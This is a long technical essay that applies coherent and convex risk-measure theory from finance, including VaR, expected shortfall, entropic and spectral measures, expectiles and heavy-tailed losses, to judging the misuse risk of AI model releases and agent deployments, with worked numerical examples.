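| Convexity | ρ(wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂) ≤ wρ(L₁) + (1 − w)ρ(L₂) for w from 0 to 1 | The risk of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the risks |

A coherent risk measure satisfies the first four axioms. A convex one satisfies the first two and convexity. Every coherent measure is convex, because positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply convexity. Föllmer and Weber (2015) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that any two of the last three axioms imply the third.

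### Monotonicity

In finance, the reason for monotonicity is that a position worth at least as much as another in every state cannot need more cash. Similarly, a release that kills no more people than another in any state should not get a higher risk score, and a developer is unlikely to object to that. But the axiom excludes some rules that people use, such as the mean plus three standard deviations. Under that rule, a release that kills exactly 100 people in every state scores 100, because its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is zero. A release that has a 20% chance of killing 100 people and otherwise kills nobody has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40, so it scores 140, even though it never kills more people than the first.

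A rule based only on capability scores also fails. It ranks a more capable model as the more dangerous release even when safeguards make that model less harmful in every state than a weaker model without them.

### Translation invariance, and what could replace cash

Part of translation invariance is harmless. If ten more people will die whatever happens, the risk should rise by ten, so a developer can read the risk in deaths. The original reason for the axiom is harder to apply to misuse, because it treats the risk as an amount of capital. A bank with a risk of $30 million can bring its risk to zero by adding $30 million.

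A developer has nothing that removes a fixed number of deaths from every state of the world. Even for cyber losses measured in dollars, setting aside cash doesn't reduce society's loss, which is the one that matters for a release decision. If a developer set aside $50 million to compensate the victims of attacks, the payment would only move the loss from the victims to the developer.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a broader version of this argument. They apply convex risk measures to AI agents, which are models that take actions such as moving money or editing records. They argue that holding capital against losses depends on three conditions: the losses share a unit, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and a later payment can make the loss good. An agent might leak credentials, misdirect funds and break a regulation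 in one session. There is no agreed way to convert these harms into a common unit, and a leak can't be undone. No later payment can make good a death caused by misuse.

Safeguards, the obvious replacement for capital, don't subtract a constant from losses. Suppose a release carries a 0.001% chance of a million deaths. Classifiers that stop nine in ten attackers would reduce the chance to 0.0001%, but a million people would still die if an attacker got through. A vaccine stockpile saves many lives, but only in a pandemic.

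Föllmer and Weber describe an extension of the theory that partly allows for this. The holder can add other assets as well as cash, including assets that pay different amounts in different states, and a position is acceptable if adding some permitted asset brings it into the original acceptance set. The vaccine stockpile would then be an asset that saves 500,000 lives in the pandemic state and none in any other. The fit is imperfect because a financial asset pays the same whatever else the bank holds, whereas a stockpile cannot save more people than would otherwise have died.

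Nagaraj and Lee deal with this by replacing subtraction with a general function from a set of controls to the harm that remains. Their risk measure is then the set of all control settings that make an agent acceptable, rather than a single number. In their simulation, an agent handles customer sessions of 12 steps each, and its owner can pay for human review of its actions and for ways to reverse them. The first unit of review reduces the 99% quantile of the financial loss by $4,056 and the last by $589, whereas each unit of cash would remove the same amount of risk. All their figures are illustrative, and the decline follows from how they model review, but diminishing returns are plausible for most safeguards.

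Translation invariance fails, as they conclude, for their set-valued measure, which describes controls. It still holds for expected shortfall, which the measure's acceptance test limits. But nobody can buy a sure reduction in misuse losses. A developer can therefore keep the axiom as a convention about units, provided that it works out how each safeguard changes the loss and then recalculates the risk. For example, it can't start with a risk of 5,000 deaths, subtract 4,900 for its classifiers and treat the remaining 100 as acceptable.

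Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that no amount of review or reversal is enough for irreversible harm. In their example, just under 0.6% of sessions contain an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. These sessions can all fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss over that 1% is at least about $29,700, above the owner's limit of $2,500. They conclude that the owner must make such transfers impossible. But the proof assumes that review never stops an irreversible transfer, which is most of what it sets out to show. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review sometimes works. The simulated average over the worst 1% is about $148,000, so review that stopped slightly more than 98% of the transfers would bring this part of the loss under the limit.

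For misuse, the assumption fits some safeguards but not others. Finding and banning an account after its owner has obtained a recipe for a pathogen does not take the recipe back. A classifier that blocks such answers acts before any harm occurs, so it counts as prevention, although it sometimes fails to block one.

### Positive homogeneity and why others dropped it

Artzner and colleagues included positive homogeneity because two copies of the same position offer no diversification. Each copy loses money exactly when the other does, so together they should need twice the capital.

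Föllmer and Schied objected that risk can grow faster than the position. A bank can sell a small holding of shares at the market price, but selling a thousand times as many would push the price down. They replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker condition of convexity. According to Föllmer and Weber, David Heath, one of the four people who introduced coherent risk measures, independently proposed the same extension. So did *Putting order in risk measures* (Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, 2002), which also connected it with the theory of pricing. Heath and Ku call these measures "weakly coherent".

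Föllmer and Weber give two more reasons why a risk measure may be convex but not coherent. First, a bank that may hold only a limited amount of a protective asset can cover a small position with it but not a large one, so the resulting measure may not be coherent even if the bank started from one that was. Second, if a regulator judges positions by expected utility and weighs each further loss more heavily than the last, the resulting measure is convex but not coherent. A developer with enough staff to vet a thousand customers but not a million is in the first situation.

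Artzner and colleagues answered the point about selling shares by saying that the analyst should include the fall in price in the loss. A position a thousand times as large then has a loss more than a thousand times as large, and the risk measure can remain homogeneous. I think this reply works for most of the ways the scale of a release matters. Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity because human oversight becomes saturated as a deployment grows, but saturated oversight means more harm per user, which an analyst can include in the loss. The axiom only covers how the risk measure changes when every loss doubles, and doubling the number of users need not double every loss.

 

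The reply is weaker when the concern is the losses themselves. A pandemic that killed five billion people might be far more than five thousand times as bad as one that killed a million, because the survivors might not be able to keep a society going. An analyst could account for this by giving the largest disasters extra weight in the loss, but the loss would then no longer be measured in deaths. A convex measure keeps deaths as the unit and puts the extra aversion in the rule that turns losses into risk. If the risk of no loss is zero, convexity also implies that multiplying every loss by ten multiplies any positive risk by at least ten, so large disasters can count for more than in proportion to their size, but not for less.

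Positive homogeneity also means that, under a coherent measure, any multiple of an acceptable position is acceptable. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable even for banks. A bank's position can gain as well as lose, so it can have a risk of zero or less even when a loss is possible. The property is stranger for misuse, where losses are never negative. If the acceptance set contained a release with an expected loss of one death, it would also have to contain one with a million times that loss in every state. Only releases that do no harm could safely belong to such a set.

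Developers can use a coherent measure without accepting every multiple of an acceptable loss if they set the limit on risk above zero. For example, the releases with a risk of at most 100 deaths form a convex set, but multiplying an acceptable loss by a million will usually take it out of that set. Positive homogeneity then applies to the measurement of harm, where it is reasonable, but not to the decision about how much harm to accept.

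### Adding losses and averaging them

Artzner and colleagues argued for subadditivity on the grounds that a merger should not create extra risk. Without subadditivity, a trader could reduce the margin an exchange demanded by holding two positions in separate accounts. They also argued that it helps managers, because if two trading desks each stay within a limit, the firm's total risk is at most the sum of the two limits.

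Both arguments apply to misuse. If a developer's rule is not subadditive, a release that would fail as a whole might pass when split into two products. A company with separate biosecurity and cybersecurity teams would also like to give each team a risk limit and know that the total risk stays within the sum of the limits, which the 99% quantile does not guarantee. Subadditivity only covers losses that add up. If hackers shut down hospitals during an epidemic, more people may die than from the two events separately, and the analyst has to count those extra deaths as a further loss.

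Convexity is harder to interpret. Föllmer and Schied's survey, *Convex and coherent risk measures*, explains it with an investor who splits resources between two options. With half the money in each, the investor gets half of each outcome in every state, and this diversification should not increase the risk. A developer can't split its releases this way. Giving one model to half its customers and another to the rest does not halve the harm from each, because an attacker will look for whichever model is more useful.

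Convexity applies to the average of two losses, not to a coin toss that decides which model to release. Suppose releasing the first model would certainly cause 1,000 deaths and releasing the second would cause none. The average of the two losses is 500 deaths for certain, while the coin toss leads to either 1,000 deaths or none. Föllmer and Weber treat conditions on random choices between loss distributions separately.

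The better reason for a developer to insist on convexity comes from a theorem that connects it with disagreement about probabilities. The usual argument from diversification gives a developer little reason to do so.

### The dual representation

For a finite list of states, Föllmer and Schied prove that ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when it has this form:

ρ(L) = the largest value of E_Q(L) − α(Q) over all probability models Q

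Here Q is a model that assigns a probability to every state, E_Q(L) is the expected loss if Q is right, and α(Q) is the penalty for using Q. To apply this formula, called the dual representation, the analyst calculates the expected loss under every such model, subtracts that model's penalty, and takes the largest result. A penalty of zero means the model's expected loss counts in full, and an infinite penalty means the analyst ignores the model. A coherent measure needs only these two penalties, so the risk is the largest expected loss over a chosen set of models.

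Half of the proof is short. Here α(Q) is the largest expected loss of any acceptable position under Q. By the definition of ρ, L − ρ(L) is acceptable, so its expected value under Q is at most α(Q). Rearranging gives ρ(L) ≥ E_Q(L) − α(Q) for every Q, so the risk is at least as large as the formula's result.

The other half shows that it is no larger. Suppose that L − m is still unacceptable for some number m larger than the formula's result. With three states, every loss is a point in space, and the acceptable losses form a convex solid that includes its surface. A plane can separate this solid from any point outside it, such as L − m. The plane corresponds to a set of weights, one for each state, under which L − m has a higher weighted total than any acceptable loss. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, lowering an acceptable loss far enough in that state would raise its weighted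 total above that of L − m, while monotonicity would keep the loss acceptable. Rescaling the weights to add up to one therefore gives a probability model Q. Under this model E_Q(L) − m is greater than α(Q), so m is less than E_Q(L) − α(Q), which contradicts the choice of m.

In a hypothetical example of how the formula behaves, a release has three possible outcomes, and the developer and an outside critic disagree about their probabilities.

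| | No attack | Contained outbreak | Pandemic | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Developer's model | 98.999% | 1% | 0.001% | 20 |
| Critic's model | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% | 1,050 |

Suppose the company gives its own model no penalty and the critic's model a penalty of 400 deaths, and ignores all other models. The two results are 20 and 1,050 − 400 = 650, and the risk is the larger one, 650. With no penalty on either model, the measure would be coherent and the risk would be 1,050. With a penalty above 1,030, the critic's model would have no effect and the risk would be 20.

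The penalty is the number of extra expected deaths allowed under the critic's model. If the company's limit is 100 deaths, a release passes when its expected loss is at most 100 under the company's model and at most 500 under the critic's. The penalty isn't the probability that the critic is wrong. Someone who gave the critic a 10% chance of being right and weighted the two models accordingly would get an expected loss of 123 deaths.

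If every loss doubles, the company's own model gives 40 and the critic's gives 2,100 − 400 = 1,700, so the risk is 1,700, more than twice the original 650. If every loss falls to a tenth, the critic's result is below zero and the risk is 2, the result from the company's model. This measure is therefore convex but not positively homogeneous. It isn't subadditive either, because two identical releases, each with a risk of 650, have a combined risk of 1,700. A company that uses penalties in this way can't give two teams separate risk budgets and assume that their combined risk will stay within the sum of those budgets.

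The value of a safeguard depends on the release, whereas cash has the same value for every position. In the example, a vaccine stockpile that halves the deaths in a pandemic reduces the critic's expected loss to 550 and the risk to 150, so it is worth the same as 500 fewer deaths in every state. For the release with a tenth of the losses, the same stockpile lowers the risk from 2 to 1.5, so it is worth half a death.

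The choice between coherent and convex measures is mostly a choice about how to treat extreme models. Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons, for example, cover a very wide range, and a coherent measure that includes the whole range gives the same result as one that includes only the top. A convex measure's penalty lets an analyst include the pessimistic figure without letting it determine the result on its own, but the theorem does not specify which penalty to choose. One common method is to give larger penalties to models further from a reference model. Föllmer and Schied show that using relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, as the penalty gives the entropic risk measure.

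The penalty usually reflects how implausible a model is. Nagaraj and Lee instead interpret it as what an attack would cost the attacker, which fits misuse better because attackers choose what to do. However, subtracting the attacker's cost from the victims' loss requires a common unit, and Nagaraj and Lee argue elsewhere that harms of different kinds do not have one. Their calculations avoid the subtraction by including five models of the attacker with no penalty and leaving out a sixth, a coordinated campaign, as too costly to mount. Because no model is partly penalized, this part of the calculation is a coherent worst case.

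### Known states and disputed probabilities

Some risk measures are useless without reliable probabilities, but the general theory does not require them. The axioms are conditions on losses in states and do not involve probabilities. Föllmer and Weber stress that nobody has to fix a probability model in advance. Probabilities enter through the dual representation, as a range of models that the analyst takes more or less seriously.

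A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of the loss, so it needs one given distribution. Quantiles and expected shortfall, in their usual forms, are law-invariant. Suppose the developer thinks that an attack by amateurs and an attack by a government each have a 1% chance. One release would kill 1,000 people if the amateurs attack, and another would kill 1,000 if the government does. The two losses have the same distribution, so every law-invariant measure gives them the same number. But if a critic agrees about the amateurs and puts the government's chance at 5%, the larger of the two expected losses is 10 deaths for the first release and 50 for the second. A measure that uses both sets of probabilities can reflect that they disagree about only one of the releases.

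The theory does take the list of states and the loss in each as given. If the risk of no loss is zero, monotonicity and translation invariance imply that the risk cannot exceed the largest loss on the list. Under the bounded curve in the last section, a measure that meets these conditions could not put the risk of one attack above $21 million, however pessimistic the probabilities.

When there are infinitely many states, analysts often add a reference model, even if they don't trust its probabilities. Föllmer and Schied's version of the theorem for this case needs an extra continuity condition, and it requires every model under consideration to give zero probability to whatever the reference model treats as impossible. A zero in the reference model is therefore much more serious than a small probability, which other models can raise. If SaferAI's model, which leaves out unlisted routes, were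 the reference model, no choice of penalties could make the risk measure account for those routes.

An analyst can add a state called "something else", but then has to give it a loss. Suppose the three-state example gains a fourth state in which 100 million people die, and the critic takes its probability from the chance of no attack. A probability of one in a million raises the risk from 650 to 750. A probability of one in 100,000 raises it to 1,650, most of which comes from an event that nobody has described.

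## Choosing a risk measure: four candidates on one example

The axioms exclude some rules, but they are satisfied by infinitely many measures, which can give very different numbers for the same release. Suppose one domain of misuse has a 0.8% chance each year of causing a loss of 100 units, and otherwise causes no loss. If a unit is 1,000 deaths, that loss is 100,000 deaths.

### Five numbers for one domain

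The benchmark is the mean, which is 0.8% of 100, or 0.8 units. It satisfies all the axioms, so it is coherent, but it gives no extra weight to large losses. A guaranteed loss of 0.8 units every year would have the same mean.

Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the 99% quantile of the annual loss. The loss exceeds zero in only 0.8% of years, so VaR is zero, as it would be for a model that could never hurt anyone. VaR is monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, but neither subadditive nor convex.

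Expected shortfall (ES) at the 99% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. The catastrophe takes up 0.8 percentage points of that 1%, and years without loss take up the other 0.2, so ES is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. ES is coherent. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases, and they consider the expected loss the more natural thing to ask about. Föllmer and Weber add that ES is the smallest law-invariant convex measure that never falls below VaR.

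The entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)], is convex but not coherent. The parameter θ sets the aversion to large losses. The exponential gives large losses extra weight before averaging, and taking the logarithm and dividing by θ converts the result back into units of loss. With θ = 0.05, the weight doubles for about every 14 extra units of loss, so a loss of 100 has about 148 times the weight of no loss. The average weight is 0.992 × 1 + 0.008 × 148.4 = 2.18, which gives a risk of ln(2.18)/0.05, or about 15.6. Under this measure, a sure loss of 15.6 is as bad as a 0.8% chance of losing 100.

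The worst case is the largest possible loss, here 100. It is coherent, and it uses the probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible.

ES is easy to miscalculate when losses take only a few values, as they do here. Many authors call it conditional value at risk (CVaR) and define it as the average of all losses at or above VaR. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling the social harms of language models, uses this definition at the 95% level for its main safety comparison. In the example VaR is zero, so this definition averages every outcome and gives 0.8 instead of 80. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 100, and would still give 100 if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. The correct formula, explained in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008), counts only as much of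 the probability at VaR as is needed to fill the worst 1%. *SHARP*'s definition causes little error when a test set is large and scores rarely tie. But its worst 5% is a share of test prompts rather than of years, so its CVaR would not estimate yearly harm even with the correct formula.

### Changing the size and the chance

The table shows how the five numbers change with the inputs. VaR and ES are at the 99% level, and θ is 0.05.

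| Yearly chance and loss | Mean | VaR | ES | Entropic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% chance of 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 15.6 | 100 |
| 0.8% chance of 200 | 1.6 | 0 | 160 | 103.5 | 200 |
| 1.5% chance of 100 | 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 23.3 | 100 |
| 5% chance of 100 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 42.5 | 100 |
| 0.08% chance of 100 | 0.08 | 0 | 8 | 2.2 | 100 |

When the loss doubles, VaR stays at zero, and would do so even if the loss were a million units. The mean, ES and the worst case double, while the entropic value rises more than sixfold. That sixfold increase comes from the choice of θ, not from evidence about how much worse 200,000 deaths are than 100,000, though a developer may well think they are more than twice as bad.

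As the chance rises from 0.8% to 1.5%, VaR jumps from 0 to 100 when the chance passes 1%, while ES rises steadily to 100 and then stays there. Between 1.5% and 5%, neither changes, although the mean more than triples. Suppose better classifiers cut the chance from 5% to 1.5%, which prevents 70% of the catastrophes. VaR, ES and the worst case would all stay at 100, so a developer who judged safeguards by any of these measures would see no reason to install the classifiers.

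ES has a different limitation when catastrophes are rarer than 1%. If a domain causes no loss in at least 99% of years, its ES is exactly 100 times its mean, so ES ranks such domains in the same order as the mean does. A 0.8% chance of losing 100 units and a 0.0008% chance of losing 100,000 units both have an ES of 80. At 1,000 deaths per unit, the second loss is 100 million deaths. People usually prefer ES to the mean because ES gives more weight to the tail, but for a single catastrophe this rare, ES only multiplies the mean by 100.

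The entropic measure does distinguish these two domains, but it may give too much weight to the rare catastrophe in the second. It gives 15.6 for the first domain and about 99,765 for the second, which is nearly the worst case, even though the catastrophe in the second domain would happen once in 125,000 years.

Sarykalin and colleagues point out that ignoring the extreme tail can be an advantage when the tail is modelled poorly. VaR estimates are more stable than ES estimates, and a poor tail model can make ES perform worse than VaR on new data. The tail of a misuse distribution is certainly modelled poorly, since the model rests on judgement, but it also contains nearly all the harm. In the example, VaR is stable because it is zero, so it gives a developer no information about that harm.

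### A formula for expected shortfall

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate ES without first finding the quantile:

ES at level α = the smallest value of c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) over all numbers c

At the 99% level, dividing by 1 − α means multiplying by 100. Raising c by one unit adds one to the first term and lowers the second by roughly 100 times the chance that the loss exceeds c. The total therefore falls as long as that chance is above 1%, which is why VaR is a value of c that gives the minimum. In the example, c = 0 gives 100 × 0.8 = 80 and any higher c gives more, so ES is 80. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.5%, c = 0 gives 150 and c = 100 gives 100, so ES is 100.

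The first proof covered only loss distributions without jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended it to losses like the one in the example. An analyst who has simulated 100,000 years of misuse can use the formula by replacing the expectation with the average over those years.

The formula also helps in choosing between designs, because a computer can search for the best c and the best design together. If the loss in every state is a convex function of the design, as it is when spending has steadily diminishing returns, the search cannot get stuck at a design that is only better than its neighbours. VaR offers no such guarantee. However, Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that the design changes the loss in each state and not the probabilities of the states. This assumption fits a vaccine stockpile, but a classifier mostly changes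 the chance that an attack succeeds. An analyst can still calculate ES for each setting of the classifier but cannot rely on the guarantee to find the best one.

### The probabilities behind each number

The dual representation explains most of the behaviour in the table. ES at the 99% level is the largest expected loss under any probability model that raises the probability of each event at most a hundredfold:

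ES = the largest E_Q(L) over all models Q with Q(A) ≤ 100 × P(A) for every event A

Here P is the developer's own model. The factor is 1/(1 − α) in general and 100 in this example. Multiplying the 0.8% chance by 100 gives 80%, and 80% of 100 is 80, so ES is 80. A 1.5% chance would become 150%, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so ES would be 100. A one-in-a-million probability can rise to at most one in 10,000.

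This lets a developer also read the level α as a statement about how far the model's probabilities might be too low. The estimates for novel biological weapons that Mowshowitz cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If a developer's model used the lowest figure, ES at the 99% level would allow for a chance up to 100 times higher, or 1 in 200. Allowing for 1 in 50 would take a factor of 400, which means a level of 99.75%.

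The entropic measure has no such cap. It allows any probability model that keeps impossible events impossible, but charges each one a penalty:

entropic risk = the largest value of E_Q(L) − (1/θ) × H(Q, P) over all models Q

H(Q, P) is relative entropy, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. In the example, under the model that gives the largest result, the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.8% to about 54%. That model's expected loss is 54.5 and its penalty is 38.9, a difference of 15.6.

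The penalty for treating the catastrophe as certain is 20 × ln(125), or about 97 units, however large the loss is. Subtracting it from a loss of 100 leaves only about 3 units. Subtracting it from a loss of 200 leaves about 103, and the model that gives the largest result puts the chance of catastrophe above 99%. This is why the entropic value jumps to 103.5 when the loss doubles. For still larger losses, the entropic value is roughly the loss minus 97, so each further unit of loss adds almost a full unit of risk. With some heavy-tailed distributions, the entropic value is infinite.

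### Spectral measures

ES gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst 1% and no weight to the rest. A developer may prefer a more gradual rule. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) sorts the outcomes from worst to best, assigns a weight to each position, and takes the weighted average. He proves that the result is coherent exactly when no weight is negative, the weights add up to one, and no outcome gets more weight than a worse one. VaR fails the last condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the outcomes worse than it.

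Measures of this kind are called spectral, and each is also a weighted average of ES at different levels. The mean is ES over all outcomes, so a developer could take half the mean plus half the ES at 99%. For the original domain this gives 0.4 + 40 = 40.4. The result is 52.5 when the chance of catastrophe is 5% and 50.75 when it is 1.5%, so the classifiers that prevented 70% of catastrophes would now lower the number, though only slightly. Putting more weight on the mean would increase the difference.

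*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a spectral measure to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Each step gets a safety cost, and the measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the task's total cost. The paper uses this measure rather than the mean because a severe failure with a tiny probability hardly changes the mean. A developer can observe some of the tail by having an agent repeat a task thousands of times, but can't rerun a year of misuse in the same way.

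A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the loss distribution. Föllmer and Weber present a theorem that every law-invariant coherent measure is the largest of a set of weighted averages of ES at different levels. For convex measures, a penalty is first subtracted from each average. If one release has a lower ES than another at every level, it therefore cannot have a higher risk under any law-invariant convex measure, so the developer can compare the two without choosing among these measures.

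In the table, one domain has a 0.8% chance of losing 200 and another has a 1.5% chance of losing 100. The first has a higher ES at every level, so every law-invariant convex measure ranks it as at least as bad. VaR at the 99% level reverses the order, giving 0 for the first and 100 for the second. If the second domain's chance of loss is 5% instead of 1.5%, the ranking depends on which convex measure is used. The first domain is then worse by ES at the 99% level, 160 against 100, but better at the 95% level, 32 against 100.

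### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't specify α or θ. In the original domain, ES is 16 at the 95% level, 80 at 99% and 100 at 99.9%. The entropic value is 1.4 with θ = 0.01, 15.6 with θ = 0.05 and 51.8 with θ = 0.1. As Föllmer and Weber note, the entropic measure approaches the mean as θ falls towards zero and the worst case as θ grows. A developer could get almost any number between 0.8 and 100 without violating the axioms for convex measures.

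The level also determines how clearly ES separates releases that differ only in the far tail. The invented releases A and B had the same mean and the same 99% quantile, although only B could kill a million people. At the 99% level, ES is 1,000 for A and about 1,100 for B. At the 99.9% level, it is still 1,000 for A but rises to about 10,100 for B.

The appropriate value of θ also depends on the unit of loss. If an analyst switches from thousands of deaths to single deaths, the loss changes from 100 to 100,000, and θ should fall from 0.05 to 0.00005. If the analyst forgets to change θ, the entropic value is about 99,900 deaths instead of 15,600. ES avoids this problem because its level α has no unit.

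Researchers have tried adding requirements to narrow the choice, but different requirements lead to different measures. One such requirement is elicitability, which means forecasters can be scored in a way that rewards them for reporting the right value. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) uses the result that expectiles are the only measures that are coherent, law-invariant and elicitable. The 99% expectile is the level at which the amount by which losses exceed it, averaged over all outcomes, is one ninety-ninth of the average amount by which they fall below it. In the original domain it is about 44. It rises to 60 when the chance of the loss is 1.5% and to 84 when the chance is 5%, so unlike ES it keeps rising as the loss becomes more likely.

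A developer who widens access in stages might instead want to plan by working backwards from the last stage, a method called dynamic programming. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of decisions in which the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain. It proves that, among monotone, law-invariant measures, only the mean, the worst case and the best case are compatible with dynamic programming in general. A developer who uses ES or the entropic measure for such a problem needs a different method, such as tracking additional information at each stage.

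Someone who wants a number that errors in the far tail cannot change has reason to return to VaR. Föllmer and Weber conclude that no law-invariant measure has every desirable property. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) consider whether an objective rule for combining two measures could settle the choice, but they find nearly as many legitimate rules as there are measures, so the developer has to choose and give reasons.

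For banks, *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) compares VaR, ES and expectiles and favours ES, with reservations about how to estimate it and check it against outcomes. ES is probably the best starting point for misuse too, because people can understand it without knowing the theory and it has no unit-dependent parameter. But one level is not enough, because for a single catastrophe ES is a fixed multiple of the mean if the chance is below 1 − α, and the size of the loss if the chance is above it. A developer who reports ES at 95%, 99% and 99.9%, together with the mean, shows both the chance and the size, and lets a critic see whether the ranking of two releases depends on the level.

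| Measure | What the developer must choose | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing further | Responds to every change in chance or size | No extra aversion to catastrophe |
| VaR | Level α | Unaffected by errors in the far tail | Can be zero for a domain that could kill millions |
| ES | Level α | Coherent and easy to explain | Stops responding to the chance of a single catastrophe above 1 − α |
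| Entropic | θ, in the right unit | Larger losses count more than proportionally | Very sensitive to θ; can come close to the worst case |
| Worst case | The list of possible outcomes | Needs no probabilities | Gives no credit for making a catastrophe rarer |
| Spectral | A weight for each part of the distribution | Can combine the mean with several levels of ES | The weights are hard to justify to an outsider |
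| Expectile | Level, between 50% and 100% | Coherent, and allows forecasters to be scored | Hard to explain |

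## Heavy tails: when the number is infinite or set by the cap

The catastrophes in the last section had a known size, such as 100 units. Real damage varies, and if it follows a power law, both the mean and expected shortfall can be infinite. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1, it has the form

P(L > x) = 1/x^a for every x of at least 1

where a is the tail index. With an index of 2, the chance of exceeding a level falls a hundredfold when the level rises tenfold. With an index of 1, it falls only tenfold.

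### Expected shortfall for a Pareto loss

VaR at the 99% level is the value v for which 1/v^a equals 1%, so v = 100^(1/a). ES is the average of the losses above v. Among those losses, the chance of exceeding x is (v/x)^a, which is the same distribution with a minimum of v instead of 1. A Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 has a mean of a/(a − 1) if the index is above 1, so

ES = v × a/(a − 1)

| Tail index | Mean | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
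|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | infinite | 100 | infinite |
| 0.5 | infinite | 10,000 | infinite |

Dividing the tail into layers, with losses from 100 to 200, from 200 to 400, and so on, shows why ES becomes infinite at an index of 1. With an index of 2, each layer adds half as much to the mean as the one before, so the total is finite. With an index of 1, each of the infinitely many layers adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. With an index of 0.5, each layer adds about 41% more than the one before.

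ES becomes unreliable even before the tail index falls to 1, because nobody can estimate the index for misuse to within 0.05. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 raises VaR from 66 to 80, but raises ES from 724 to about 1,690.

Infinite means can come from ordinary-looking models. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of 1 divided by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Pareto loss with an index of 1 and has an infinite mean. So if the damage from an attack were inversely proportional to the share of defences that held, and every share were equally likely, the mean damage would be infinite.

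SaferAI's formula for expected annual loss would then have no finite answer, because it multiplies by the average damage per success. A simulation could hide this, since the average of any finite number of runs is finite. But Chen and Wang point out that this average grows without limit as the number of runs increases, so the result would depend on how many runs the analyst did.

### Other measures have the same problem

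The entropic measure is infinite for every power law, even one with an index of 3, for which ES is only 7, because its exponential weights eventually grow faster than any power of the loss. With θ = 0.05 and an index of 3, doubling the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 divides the chance of exceeding it by eight but multiplies the exponential weight by about 5 × 10²¹.

The dual representation leads to the same conclusion. The penalty for treating a loss above x as certain is (a/θ) ln x, or 60 ln x in this example. For x = 1 million, the penalty is about 829, so the risk is at least 999,171. Because the penalty grows much more slowly than the loss, this lower bound grows without limit as x increases. Föllmer and Weber describe the entropic measure's natural domain as the losses for which exp(cL) has a finite mean for every positive c. The log-normal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve,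 also fails this condition, although its mean is finite.

Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, proved that no coherent measure on an atomless probability space gives a finite number to every random loss. A space is atomless if every event with positive probability can be divided into less likely ones.

His proof relies on general results about linear functions, but a more direct argument shows where the infinity comes from. A coherent measure is never lower than the expected loss under any probability model Q in its set. Given one such Q, we can divide the states into two halves that the developer's own model treats as equally likely, and at least one half must have probability 1/2 or more under Q. We can divide that half the same way, and at least one of the resulting quarters must have probability 1/4 or more under Q, and so on forever.

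We can now construct a loss that is 2 units in the chosen half, with 4 more in the chosen quarter, 8 more in the chosen eighth, and so on. This loss is finite with probability one, because almost every state eventually falls outside the chosen part. Yet each step adds at least one unit to the expected loss under Q (2 × 1/2, then 4 × 1/4, then 8 × 1/8). By monotonicity, the risk is larger than any finite number.

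Delbaen concludes indirectly from this theorem that VaR, which is finite for every random loss, cannot be subadditive. He allows coherent measures to be infinite, and interprets an infinite value as a risk that no amount of capital can make acceptable, like one that nobody can insure. A bank can refuse such a position, but a developer may not have an equivalent option. If attackers can already cause losses with an infinite mean, the total risk is infinite whether or not the developer releases the model. It would remain infinite even if classifiers stopped 999 in every 1,000 attacks.

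For law-invariant measures, a second theorem shows that the theory works for all losses with a finite mean. *The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* (Filipović and Svindland, 2008) proves that, under a continuity condition, a law-invariant convex measure for bounded losses extends in exactly one way to all losses with a finite mean. Without that condition there could be several extensions. For example, the mean on bounded losses extends to the mean on all these losses, but also to a rule that gives infinity for every unbounded loss.

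Their proof divides the outcomes into a finite number of groups and replaces each loss with its group's average. This averaging never raises the risk. As the groups become finer, the risk of the averaged loss approaches the risk of the original. The method needs a finite mean, because otherwise at least one group would have no finite average.

Averaging over a single group also shows why a law-invariant convex measure is infinite when the mean loss is infinite. If the risk of no loss is zero, the risk of any bounded loss is at least its mean. If an infinite-mean loss is capped at M, the risk of the uncapped loss is at least the mean of the capped loss, which grows without limit as M rises. Expectiles and spectral measures are therefore infinite for such losses. A measure that is not law-invariant could stay finite, but only if every probability model it uses has a thinner tail than the developer's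 own.

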